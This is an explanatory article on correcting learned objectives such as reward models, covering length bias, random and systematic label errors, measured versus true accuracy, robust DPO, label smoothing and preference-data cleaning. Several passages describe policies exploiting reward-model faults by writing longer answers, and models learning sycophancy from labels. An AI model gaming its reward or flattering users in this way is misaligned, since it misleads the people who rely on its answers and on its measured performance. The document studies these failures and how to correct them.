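# When correcting a learned objective should cost measured performance and when it should not

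## Learned objectives, their labels and their scores

A learned objective is a scoring rule that developers fit to data and then use to train another system or to select or judge its outputs. The most common example in work on language models is the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number rating the response. Developers rely on reward models because nobody can write a formula for "helpful" or "well explained", but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. However, a reward model learns whatever separates the preferred answers from the others, including things its developers never wanted, so they often have to correct it afterwards.

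Suppose a team finds that its reward model gives higher scores to longer answers, almost regardless of content. The team changes the training data so that length no longer predicts which answer wins, then retrains the model. The link between length and score weakens, but the new model also agrees less often with held-out human comparisons. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem. Balancing the data by length reduced accuracy on one set of human comparisons from 61.5% to 52.6%.

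Such a fall has two possible explanations. The correction may have done harm, because longer answers really were better on average and the model can no longer use length as evidence of quality. Or the people who labelled the test comparisons may have been as biased towards long answers as those who labelled the training data, in which case part of the old model's accuracy came from matching that bias. Both can be true to some degree, and the accuracy figure does not show how much each contributed to the fall.

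### How developers build a reward model

The training data is a set of comparisons. A developer has a language model write two responses to a prompt and asks an annotator which is better. The annotator's choice labels one response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Some interfaces let annotators show how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers mostly reduce this to a plain choice before training, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The label is only relative, so the chosen response may be the less bad of two wrong ones.

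The annotator can be another language model that chooses between responses by following written instructions. Lambert puts the cost at less than a cent per comparison, against a dollar or more for a human label. One dataset that Singhal and colleagues used instead takes its preferences from upvotes on technical question-and-answer sites, and the answer with more votes counts as the better one. In mathematics, a program can compare each response with the known solution and mark the correct one as chosen.

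To get from choices to scores, developers usually apply a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and d for the difference r(A) − r(B). The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that an annotator prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would change none of the probabilities. A single score therefore means nothing without the score of another response to the same prompt.

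The reward model is normally a language model that already follows instructions, with a small extra layer that outputs the score. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two points, so most of the adjustment comes from pairs that the model currently gets wrong.

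Answer quality affects this calculation only through the labels. If annotators chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one, a model can lower its penalty by giving longer answers higher scores, whether annotators chose them because they were more informative or because they looked like more work.

Developers usually test the finished model by its held-out accuracy. They keep some comparisons out of training and count how often the model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. Guessing gets 50% of pairs right. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly sets one right answer against three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25% of those right.

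The source of the answer key also matters. Malik and colleagues distinguish tests with known right answers from tests of agreement with somebody's preferences. A few lines of code can check whether a response followed the instruction "Answer without the letter u", so a model that starts to prefer responses containing that letter has got worse at the task. When the question is which of two replies gives better emotional support, the key is an opinion, and a model can lose accuracy by disagreeing with the key where the key is wrong. The puzzle in the length example comes from this second kind of test.

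### What developers use the scores for

Reward models have three main uses. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model supplies the training signal for a second model, the policy. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Because the scores are only a stand-in for quality, developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen copy of its starting point. Training therefore maximises

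average score − β × (distance from the frozen copy)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets how tightly the penalty holds the policy back.

Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees the highest-scoring response. Some developers also fine-tune the policy on the winning responses, a method called rejection sampling.

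The remaining use is scoring other models and their outputs. Developers filter training data with reward models and compare systems using language models as judges. Such a judge may not have been trained with the Bradley-Terry method, but it does the same job, and a bias towards long answers distorts its rankings in the same way.

A fault in the reward model does more damage in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N selection. In best-of-N selection, a reward model that overvalues length can at worst pick the longest of the N responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to write longer responses and may end up producing text unlike anything in the test set. The analysis in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) centers on this gap. Developers check a correction on a fixed collection of responses, but the policy responds to the corrected scores on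 text it writes itself.

They also point out that accuracy measures only which response scored higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher it scored. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore still produce different policies. Malik and colleagues try to test for some of this with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should give "red" and "green" similar scores, with a wider gap separating both from any wrong answer.

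Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen reference copy of the policy. The policy's probabilities act as an implicit reward, so developers have no separate model to inspect or correct before errors in the labels affect the policy.

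### The true target, the label and the score

The true target, the label and the score are easy to confuse. The true target is what the labels are meant to record, such as which answer helps the user more. The label is what the annotator picked, and the score is the number that the reward model computes. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has long distinguished the thing being measured (the construct) from the instrument that measures it (the indicator). *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to preference data.

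Held-out accuracy compares scores with labels. It is a form of measured performance, meaning performance against whatever labels or benchmark the developers have. True performance is performance against the true target. Developers can rarely measure it directly, but they can come closer by collecting labels from a better source, such as an expert's judgement or a later outcome. Measured and true performance move together when the labels follow the target closely, so a fall in accuracy then means that true performance has fallen too. Otherwise, one can rise while the other falls.

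Ghafouri and colleagues point out that ordinary labelling practice relies on the assumptions that the annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers of annotators who disagree produces the right one. They think this is reasonable when one response is clearly better, the annotators understand the question in the same way, and their views are stable. It is much less safe for a word like "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. In that case, there may be no single true target for the labels to match.

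### Label errors and value constraints

Where there is a target, labels can miss it in two ways. The first is random label error, in which wrong labels do not depend on any feature of the response. For example, an annotator building a preference dataset may mean to click on the left-hand response but click on the right-hand one instead. In the long run, such mistakes do not favour any kind of response.

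Label error is systematic when the wrong labels lean in a predictable direction. Suppose the contest rules ask only about taste, but the judge gives higher marks to bigger cakes. Anyone who studied the results could learn to win by baking bigger cakes, and a reward model can learn a bias from its labels in the same way. Preference data may favour length, lists and headings, or answers that flatter the user or agree with them (sycophancy). Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. But human bias is low only by comparison, and Lambert also traces sycophancy and wordiness in models back to human labellers.

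A feature that looks suspect may still be partly legitimate. A longer answer, for example, can be longer because it says more, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. For this reason, *One Bias After Another* (2026), a paper on persistent faults in reward models, aims to remove the effect of length on scores only among equally correct answers. A correction that removes real information along with the error is an overcorrection, and it lowers true performance.

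Some corrections enforce a value constraint, a requirement that developers or lawmakers impose on a model for ethical, legal or safety reasons, even when the labels are correct and the model predicts accurately without it. For example, a car insurer may be barred from using sex to set premiums, even if its claims records are perfectly accurate and men and women differ in how much they cost to insure. Leaving out sex makes its predictions somewhat less accurate, and better records would not remove that loss. The insurer accepts it to treat customers in a way that the law considers fair.

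An engineer can subtract a feature's effect from a model's scores with the same few lines of code whether the feature entered through careless labelling, carried real information about quality, or predicted well but was still unacceptable. To tell which case applies, the engineer has to know how the labels relate to the true target and why the team wanted the change.

A team can misread a fall in accuracy in two opposite ways. If it treats every fall as damage, it will undo any correction that lowers its score on the test labels. The reward model will keep its old fault, and the next policy will learn to exploit it. If the team instead attributes every fall to the removal of bias, no test result can count against a correction, and the team will discard useful information without noticing. Value constraints add to the confusion, because a team may defend a deliberate sacrifice of accuracy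 as the removal of an error, or leave an error in place because it assumes that fairness always reduces accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that a successful correction and an overcorrection can produce identical results on every score computed from a fixed set of responses, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of each response. To tell them apart, the evaluator also has to look at the responses a policy writes or selects under the corrected scores, so more test data of the same sort may not help.

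## How a correction changes the measured score and the true score

A corrected reward model and the original usually choose the same response on most pairs. They are either both right or both wrong on those pairs, so any change in accuracy must come from the disputed pairs, where they choose different responses. Each pair contains only two responses, so exactly one model is right about each disputed pair.

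Let d be the share of all pairs that the models dispute, and let p be the share of disputed pairs on which the corrected model is right. The correction gains d × p in new right answers and loses d × (1 − p) that the original model had got right. The difference is

change in accuracy = d × p − d × (1 − p) = d(2p − 1)

If the original and corrected models disagree on 100 pairs out of 1,000 and the corrected model is right on 30 of them, it gains 30 correct answers and loses 70, so accuracy falls by four percentage points. In general, if the models disagree on a fraction d of all pairs and the corrected model is right on a fraction p of those, accuracy changes by d(2p − 1). Accuracy rises when p is above one half, and it can never change by more than d.

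The same formula gives the measured change and the true change. The value of d is the same in both, because whether two models disagree doesn't depend on the labels. Only p differs, because the measured change uses the labels to determine which model was right about each disputed pair, while the true change uses the true target. Label errors on pairs where the models agree affect both scores equally, so they don't affect the measured change.

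Singhal and colleagues found an 8.9-point fall in accuracy after balancing their data by length. Suppose the two models disagreed on 30% of the pairs. The corrected model would then have matched the labels on about 35% of the disputed pairs, but for true accuracy to have risen, it must have been right on more than 50% of them. Label errors against the corrected model would therefore have to outnumber errors in its favour by more than about 15% of the disputed pairs, or 4.5% of the whole test set. A fairly low error rate can thus make a correction that raised true accuracy appear to lower it, if the errors fall mainly on disputed pairs.

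### Random errors shrink the change

Suppose that annotators choose the wrong response with probability e on every pair, whatever the responses look like. A model with true accuracy t agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e = (1 − 2e)t + e

At e = 0.2, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 68%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 74%, so a real gain of ten points shows up as six. Even a perfect model scores 80%. But the factor (1 − 2e) stays positive as long as annotators are right more often than wrong, so a true gain still appears as a gain on average.

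A smaller gain is harder to tell from chance. The number of test pairs needed to detect a gain grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so a team needs nearly three times as many pairs at e = 0.2 as it would with perfect labels, and about 25 times as many at e = 0.4. On a small test set with noisy labels, a real improvement can easily look like a loss.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a more general version for language models that mark single answers as correct or incorrect. If the judge accepts a correct answer with probability q1 and rejects an incorrect one with probability q0, then

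measured accuracy = (q0 + q1 − 1) × true accuracy + (1 − q0)

When both kinds of error have the same rate e, this becomes the formula above. When the rates differ, the measured score can be too high or too low. A judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones overrates every model with a true accuracy below 75% and underrates every model above it.

Lee and colleagues also estimate q0 and q1 on a sample of answers that people have marked, then solve the formula for the true accuracy. If both error rates are 20%, a measured score of 74% gives a true accuracy of (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 90%.

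Comparing two models this way is safe only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where the rates differed. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Google's Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but two language model judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The guarantee about the sign depends on error rates staying the same regardless of what the annotator or judge is evaluating.

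### Systematic errors can reverse the change

A hypothetical test set has 1,000 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer. In 600 pairs the longer answer is better, and annotators label all of them correctly. In the other 400 the shorter answer is better, but annotators pick the longer one in 250.

A model that always prefers the longer answer matches 600 + 250 of the 1,000 labels, so its measured accuracy is 85%. Its true accuracy is 60%. A model that judges only content matches 600 + 150 labels, so its measured accuracy is 75%, although its true accuracy is 100%. Replacing the length-following model with the content-only model lowers measured accuracy by 10 points and raises true accuracy by 40. The two models disagree on 400 pairs, so d = 0.4. The content-only model matches the labels on 150 of these, so p = 0.375, which gives the 10-point drop. Under the true target it is right on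 all 400, so p = 1, which gives the 40-point gain.

The measured score falls in this example because annotators are wrong on more than half of the disputed pairs. If they had picked the longer answer in only 150 of the 400, the content-only model would have scored 85% and the length-following model 75%. The labels would still have been biased towards length, and the measured improvement would have been only a quarter of the true improvement, but the test would have ranked the models correctly.

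The same halfway mark matters in training. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) lets the error rate vary between inputs, so errors may be correlated with some feature. It proves that if labels are wrong less than half the time for every input, the classifier with the best accuracy on the flawed labels also has the best accuracy on correct ones. However, if the highest error rate is 40%, a model one point below the best on flawed labels can be up to five points below it on correct labels. The result also assumes that training can choose any function, and it may fail for a restricted class of models. In the example, the annotators' error rate on the 400 pairs is 62.5%, so the theorem does not apply.

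Image recognition benchmarks show the same kind of reversal. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) removed correctly labelled pictures from the ImageNet test set one at a time, so that mislabelled pictures made up a growing share of it, and compared each model's accuracy on the original labels with its accuracy on corrected ones. As the share of errors grew, some models changed places in the ranking. When errors are common, choosing a model by its original score is more likely to miss the one that does best on corrected labels.

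Suppose instead that users really did want the longer answer in those 250 of the 1,000 pairs, perhaps because the short one left out steps they needed. The responses and labels are the same as before, but now all the labels are correct, and switching to the content-only model lowers the true score by 10 points.

| Model | Measured accuracy | True accuracy if the 250 labels are wrong | True accuracy if the 250 labels are right |
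|---|---|---|---|
| Length-following | 85% | 60% | 85% |
| Content-only | 75% | 100% | 75% |

If users wanted the longer answer in exactly 200 of the 250 pairs, the two models would be equally good. The correction helps if the number is lower and does harm if it is higher. The dataset is identical in every case, so no calculation on it can show how many times users wanted the longer answer.

### Why behaviour cannot separate a preference from a mistake

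Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Watching for longer does not help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

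In a preference dataset, the actions are the annotators' choices. Annotators who want long answers and choose accordingly can make exactly the same choices as annotators who want good content but mistake length for effort.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler explanation of a person's behavior does not single out the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By that measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that a person wants nothing and acts by reflex, or wants exactly whatever they do. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. Only two minus signs separate the two, so the mirror image is about as simple. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than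 the absurd ones because it has to specify the size of each human bias.

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he holds two particular cards. Alice calls Bob's bet, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have the cards, or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and take his confident play as a sign that he has them. An observer could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting her behaviour even then requires assumptions about how people act.

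The length example does not depend on the absurd planners, which a reader could fairly dismiss, because both of its explanations are ordinary. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that follows up the paper, notes that when two scientific theories make identical predictions, no data can separate them, and it does not matter which one we use to make predictions. With a reward model, the choice between explanations does matter, because the policy's longer answers will leave users better off under one and worse off under the other.

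### Assumptions that break the tie

The observer lacks what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way of pursuing it. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested assumptions that make it possible to infer a person's goals without knowing their biases in advance. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out a person who has the opposite goals and plans to fail at them, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's goals on some of the tasks. A neural network then learned how simulated agents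 planned their moves around a grid, including one agent that looked only a few steps ahead and one that underestimated the risk of slipping. Inference was still difficult under these assumptions. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network was only an approximate planner, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit.

The equivalents for a preference dataset are that annotators make the same kinds of mistakes on similar prompts, that they are right more often than wrong, and that the team knows the right answer for some pairs. The last is the most useful here. If experts carefully judged a sample of the 250 pairs, the team could use their choices to see which column of the table was closer to the truth, as long as it had reason to trust the experts over the annotators.

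Another approach is to make an assumption about the true labels. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness condition and that the observed labels are the closest version of them with a given amount of bias. They then correct the bias by reweighting the data. For reward models, a similar assumption might be that longer answers are truly no better on average than shorter ones. The correction depends on the assumption, and if it is false, the method removes real information. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, point out that some assumptions of this sort imply patterns in the biased data, which a team can check for. A missing pattern would count against the assumption, but finding it would not prove the assumption true.

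It is less clear how accurate the assumptions have to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of human behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. In its experiments, however, the inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model came closer to real behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before inferences about the reward go wrong. A rough model of annotators' bias is therefore likely to help a team correct for it, but not guaranteed to.

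### Why a binding constraint lowers the score

Suppose a team picks the most accurate model from some set of candidates and then adopts a rule, such as a value constraint, that excludes part of the set. The best model that remains cannot be more accurate than the best of the whole set:

highest accuracy among allowed models ≤ highest accuracy among all models

The two sides are equal if one of the top-scoring models already obeys the rule. Otherwise the constraint is binding, and accuracy must fall. For the car insurer, the constraint is binding if no other information can replace sex as a predictor of claims.

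The same reasoning applies when the team replaces the strict rule with a penalty and maximises accuracy minus λ times the amount of violation. Raising λ can lower the accuracy of the best choice but cannot increase it. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (2023) likewise shows theoretically that such a penalty adds to a model's expected loss. Also applying the constraint when the model makes its predictions could offset this increase. That is consistent with the argument, because the extra step changes the set of candidate models.

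The argument applies only to the measure that the team optimises. Suppose nothing in the 1,000 pairs indicates which labels are wrong. Then always choosing the longer answer gives the highest possible measured accuracy, 85%, and a rule against using length must lower measured accuracy, though it may raise true accuracy from 60% to 100%. If the measured score falls after a team adds a constraint, the team can conclude only that the constraint was binding.

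The argument also assumes that the team can find the best model for the conditions of use. With limited data it often cannot, because the model that best fits the training sample has partly learned accidents of that sample. A constraint that is roughly true can improve predictions by ruling out some of those accidents. *Deep neural networks for choice analysis* (2024) gives an example from models of how people choose between options. With a small training sample, a penalty that pushed a neural network towards behaviour the researchers considered regular improved its fit by 1.9% and made its behaviour much more regular. But when the researchers made a related penalty a thousand times stronger, the fit became 4.8% worse and regularity hardly improved.

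Training a neural network can also fail to find the best model, even with plenty of data. A constraint may steer the search towards a better solution than it would otherwise have found. In *Constrained Deep Learning using Conditional Gradient and Applications in Computer Vision* (2018), constrained training cut an image classifier's test error from 8% to 6% with less than half as many parameters. The improvement may not come entirely from better optimisation, because a smaller model can also make fewer errors on new images by fitting less of the noise in its training data.

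Finally, the test may not match the conditions of use. A reward model trained and tested on requests for detailed explanations may learn that longer answers are better, and be right about those requests. If people then use it for quick factual questions, a constraint on length could lower its test score but improve it in use. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, studied this for fairness constraints when the mix of groups changes between training and use. They found that enforcing fairness could help, fail to help or do harm under the new mix, and derived exactly when it leads to the best possible model for that mix.

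### The signs to expect

The table shows which way each score is expected to move on a fixed set of pairs, assuming the test set is large enough that chance has little effect. Lamparth and colleagues look at the trained policy instead. They classify corrections by whether the policy's true reward rises or falls, and by whether the policy has moved towards some other unwanted feature.

| What the correction does | Test labels | Measured score | True score |
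|---|---|---|---|
| Removes random errors from the training labels | Random errors, wrong less than half the time | Rises, by less than the true score | Rises |
| Removes a systematic error | Favour the corrected model on most disputed pairs | Rises | Rises |
| Removes a systematic error | Favour the original model on most disputed pairs | Falls | Rises |
| Removes real information (overcorrection) | Accurate | Falls | Falls |
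| Removes real information (overcorrection) | Biased against the removed feature | May rise | Falls |
| Imposes a binding value constraint | Accurate | Falls | Falls |
| Imposes a constraint that the best model already meets | Accurate | No change | No change |
| Imposes a roughly true constraint when data are scarce or training is poor | Accurate | May rise | May rise |
| Imposes a binding constraint when use differs from the test | Accurate, but only for the test conditions | Falls | May rise or fall in use |

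## Random errors in preference labels and how they are removed

Annotators make random errors when they rush, get tired or misunderstand the instructions. These errors don't bias a reward model, but they make the labels less informative. Errors in real datasets are probably never purely random. A tired annotator will still reject an answer in the wrong language but may choose carelessly between two similar explanations, so hard pairs have more errors than easy ones. The simplest correction methods nevertheless assume one error rate for the whole dataset.

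Under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators sometimes pick the lower-scoring response, especially when the two scores are close, so a label that favors it is not necessarily an error. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from this formula favored the lower-scoring response. A score gap of about 0.7 points on every pair would produce the same rate. Ordinary training allows for this variation and uses it, because evenly split labels on similar pairs show that the gap is small. The methods below deal with labels that flip for other reasons.

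### How often labels are wrong

A team can estimate the error rate by having a second annotator label the same pairs. If the two annotators each err independently on 20% of pairs, they will disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them, so the team can calculate the error rate from how often they disagree. The estimate will be too high if some of the disagreement reflects real differences in what people want.

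A cheaper way is to let a model look for suspicious labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, did this for five public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
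| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The flags came from Cleanlab, an open-source library for finding label errors, not from the paper's own optimal-transport method. Cleanlab starts from a classifier's predicted probabilities, normally on examples that the classifier did not train on. Each label's threshold is the average probability that the classifier gives that label across the examples that carry it. In the basic version of the method, an example is suspect when the probability of a different label exceeds that label's threshold. The table shows flagged samples as a percentage of the total.

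A flag therefore shows that a classifier confidently predicted a different label from the one the annotator gave. The annotator may have made a mistake, but the classifier may also be wrong, or the annotator may have had an unusual but sincere preference. An unflagged label may also be wrong. If most annotators favour long answers, the classifier will learn that bias and won't flag labels that share it.

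The figure for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, has another problem. Its training set contains 160,800 comparisons, so the 321,600 samples appear to be single responses. Whether a response won depends on the response it was compared with, and a classifier given only one of the two lacks that information. A good answer that lost to a better one will look like a labeling error. This may explain much of the pattern in the table, because the three datasets with low rates contain ratings of individual responses, while HH-RLHF and SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, contain comparisons.

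Another estimate of the label error rate in HH-RLHF is much lower. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) trained on the dataset with assumed error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 10% worked best. That was the lowest rate they tried, so the best value could be even lower.

Held-out accuracy provides a rough check on the random error rate. If 38.97% of comparisons had random errors, even a perfect reward model would match only about 61% of the labels on a test set with the same error rate. If a model matched 70% of them, the random error rate would have to be lower than 38.97%.

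### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

Chowdhury and colleagues' method, robust DPO, leaves every label in place and changes the penalty that training minimises. Write L(label) for the ordinary penalty on a pair, L(opposite) for the penalty if the label were reversed, and e for the error rate. The corrected penalty is

L_robust = [(1 − e) × L(label) − e × L(opposite)] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose A is the truly preferred response. With probability 1 − e the label says A, and with probability e it says B. The average corrected penalty is then

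{(1 − e) × [(1 − e)L(A) − eL(B)] + e × [(1 − e)L(B) − eL(A)]} / (1 − 2e)

The two terms containing L(B) cancel, leaving [(1 − e)² − e²] × L(A) / (1 − 2e). Since (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, the average is exactly L(A), the penalty that a correct label would have given. The corrected penalty is therefore unbiased. The same formula works for training a separate reward model.

Suppose a model scores A two points above B, so that L(A) is 0.13 and L(B) is 2.13. At e = 0.2, the corrected penalty is −0.54 when the label is right and 2.79 when it is wrong. Averaging these with weights of 80% and 20% gives 0.13, which equals L(A).

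The correction makes individual penalties more variable. In the example, the ordinary penalty differs by 2 points between a right and a wrong label, and the corrected penalty differs by 3.33. In general, label errors give the ordinary penalty a variance of e(1 − e)[L(A) − L(B)]². The correction divides by 1 − 2e, which divides this variance by (1 − 2e)². At e = 0.2, the variance becomes about 2.8 times as large.

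Leaving out the division would not help, because the division rescales every penalty equally and does not change which model has the lowest total. Random errors weaken the signal in the labels, and restoring the signal to full size magnifies the noise too. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many training pairs as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. The same factor applies to test pairs.

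### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is an older and simpler method, and its formula differs from robust DPO mainly in one sign:

L_smooth = (1 − e) × L(label) + e × L(opposite)

Label smoothing treats each preference label as probably but not certainly right. Once the model gives the labelled response a probability of 1 − e, where e is the assumed rate of wrong labels, training stops pushing the two responses' scores apart. This limits how strongly the model fits a wrong label.

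But smoothing does not recover the clean penalty. If A is truly better and e = 0.2, ordinary training on the flawed labels minimises 0.8 × L(A) + 0.2 × L(B) on average. Smoothing minimises 0.68 × L(A) + 0.32 × L(B), which is further from L(A). The model should still rank A first, but with a smaller gap. Any benefit must come from making the model less likely to memorise individual labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training. In one experiment, they trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs from the IMDb review dataset. A sentiment classifier labelled the better review in each pair, and the researchers then flipped 40% of the labels at random. The same classifier scored the trained policies, so the experiment measured true performance directly. For HH-RLHF, whose labels contain natural errors, they used language models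 as judges to measure how much training improved the policy's win rate against the responses annotators had chosen.

| Training method | IMDb score, DPO | IMDb score, separate reward model | HH-RLHF improvement, GPT-2 Large | HH-RLHF improvement, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.78 | 22.20% | 45.78% |
| Label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 | 18.34% | 39.16% |
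| Noise-corrected | 0.99 | 0.94 | 24.32% | 51.20% |

The corrected loss did best in all four columns, and smoothing did worse than ordinary training in three. The film review result is surprisingly good, since in theory training with 40% errors takes 25 times as much data. But telling positive reviews from negative ones is easy, and the policy had already reached 0.99 after 200 training steps. The HH-RLHF gains are smaller, but they come from correcting for errors that were already in the dataset. The researchers chose the 10% error rate based on accuracy on uncleaned test labels, which is reasonable if the errors in those labels are random.

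Some developers vary the smoothing from pair to pair. If annotators record how strongly they prefer a response, a developer can treat "significantly better" as a 95% probability and "negligibly better" as 65%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that these numbers are arbitrary and instead learn from the data how large a score gap each phrase represents. On held-out data, their models predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time.

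### When the assumed error rate is wrong

Robust DPO is unbiased only if the team knows the flip rate e. Suppose that 70% of annotators truly prefer A and that 10% of labels then flip, so 66% of the labels favour A. Correcting with the true rate of 10% gives an estimate of (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 70%. If the team assumes a rate of 30%, its estimate is (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 90%, and the score gap grows from about 0.8 to 2.2 points.

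Both versions rank A first, so held-out accuracy would not reveal the mistake, but a policy trained on the scores would respond to the exaggerated gap. If 80% of labels favoured A, the same assumption would give an impossible 125%, and training would push the scores apart without limit. A team that mistook the share of flagged samples in HH-RLHF, 38.97%, for the dataset's error rate could easily run into this problem.

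Even with the right error rate, the correction can go wrong if the model is flexible enough to memorise single labels. Most pairs have only one label and no second label to contradict it, so the corrected penalty keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in that label, even if the label is wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantees avoid this by assuming that the model's outputs stay within fixed bounds. In practice, a team would have to stop training early or limit the model in some other way.

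### Filtering and reweighting

Another approach is to find the wrong labels and then remove or reverse them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One method trains eight reward models on the dataset itself, averages how far they score the chosen response above the rejected one, and treats the pairs with the lowest averages as errors. Another uses six publicly available reward models and treats a pair as an error if a majority, or all six in a stricter version, score the rejected response higher. A third uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to score both responses.

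Yeh and Li added no errors of their own. They cleaned four datasets, trained Llama 3 8B on each version with DPO, and had a separate reward model score the resulting policies. The average scores for some of the methods were:

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
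| Majority vote, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the best score on every dataset. Reversing the labels of the same pairs did worse each time, and worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets. That makes sense if many of the flagged labels were correct, because removing a correct label only loses a usable pair, while reversing it adds an error. Reversal lowers the error rate only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong.

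The results for the unanimous vote are harder to explain. Every pair that all six models reject is also rejected by a majority, so the unanimous rule removes fewer pairs, with stronger evidence against each one. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF it nearly halved the policy's score, while the majority rule raised it by a third. When GPT-4o compared the policies' answers directly, it rated those from the unanimous-vote policy at least as good as those from the uncleaned one 52.5% of the time, which does not suggest a large drop in quality. Some of these differences may come from the training runs or the scoring model rather than the number of wrong labels. The scoring model may also favor the same kinds of answers as the six voting models, which would account for part of the majority vote's advantage.

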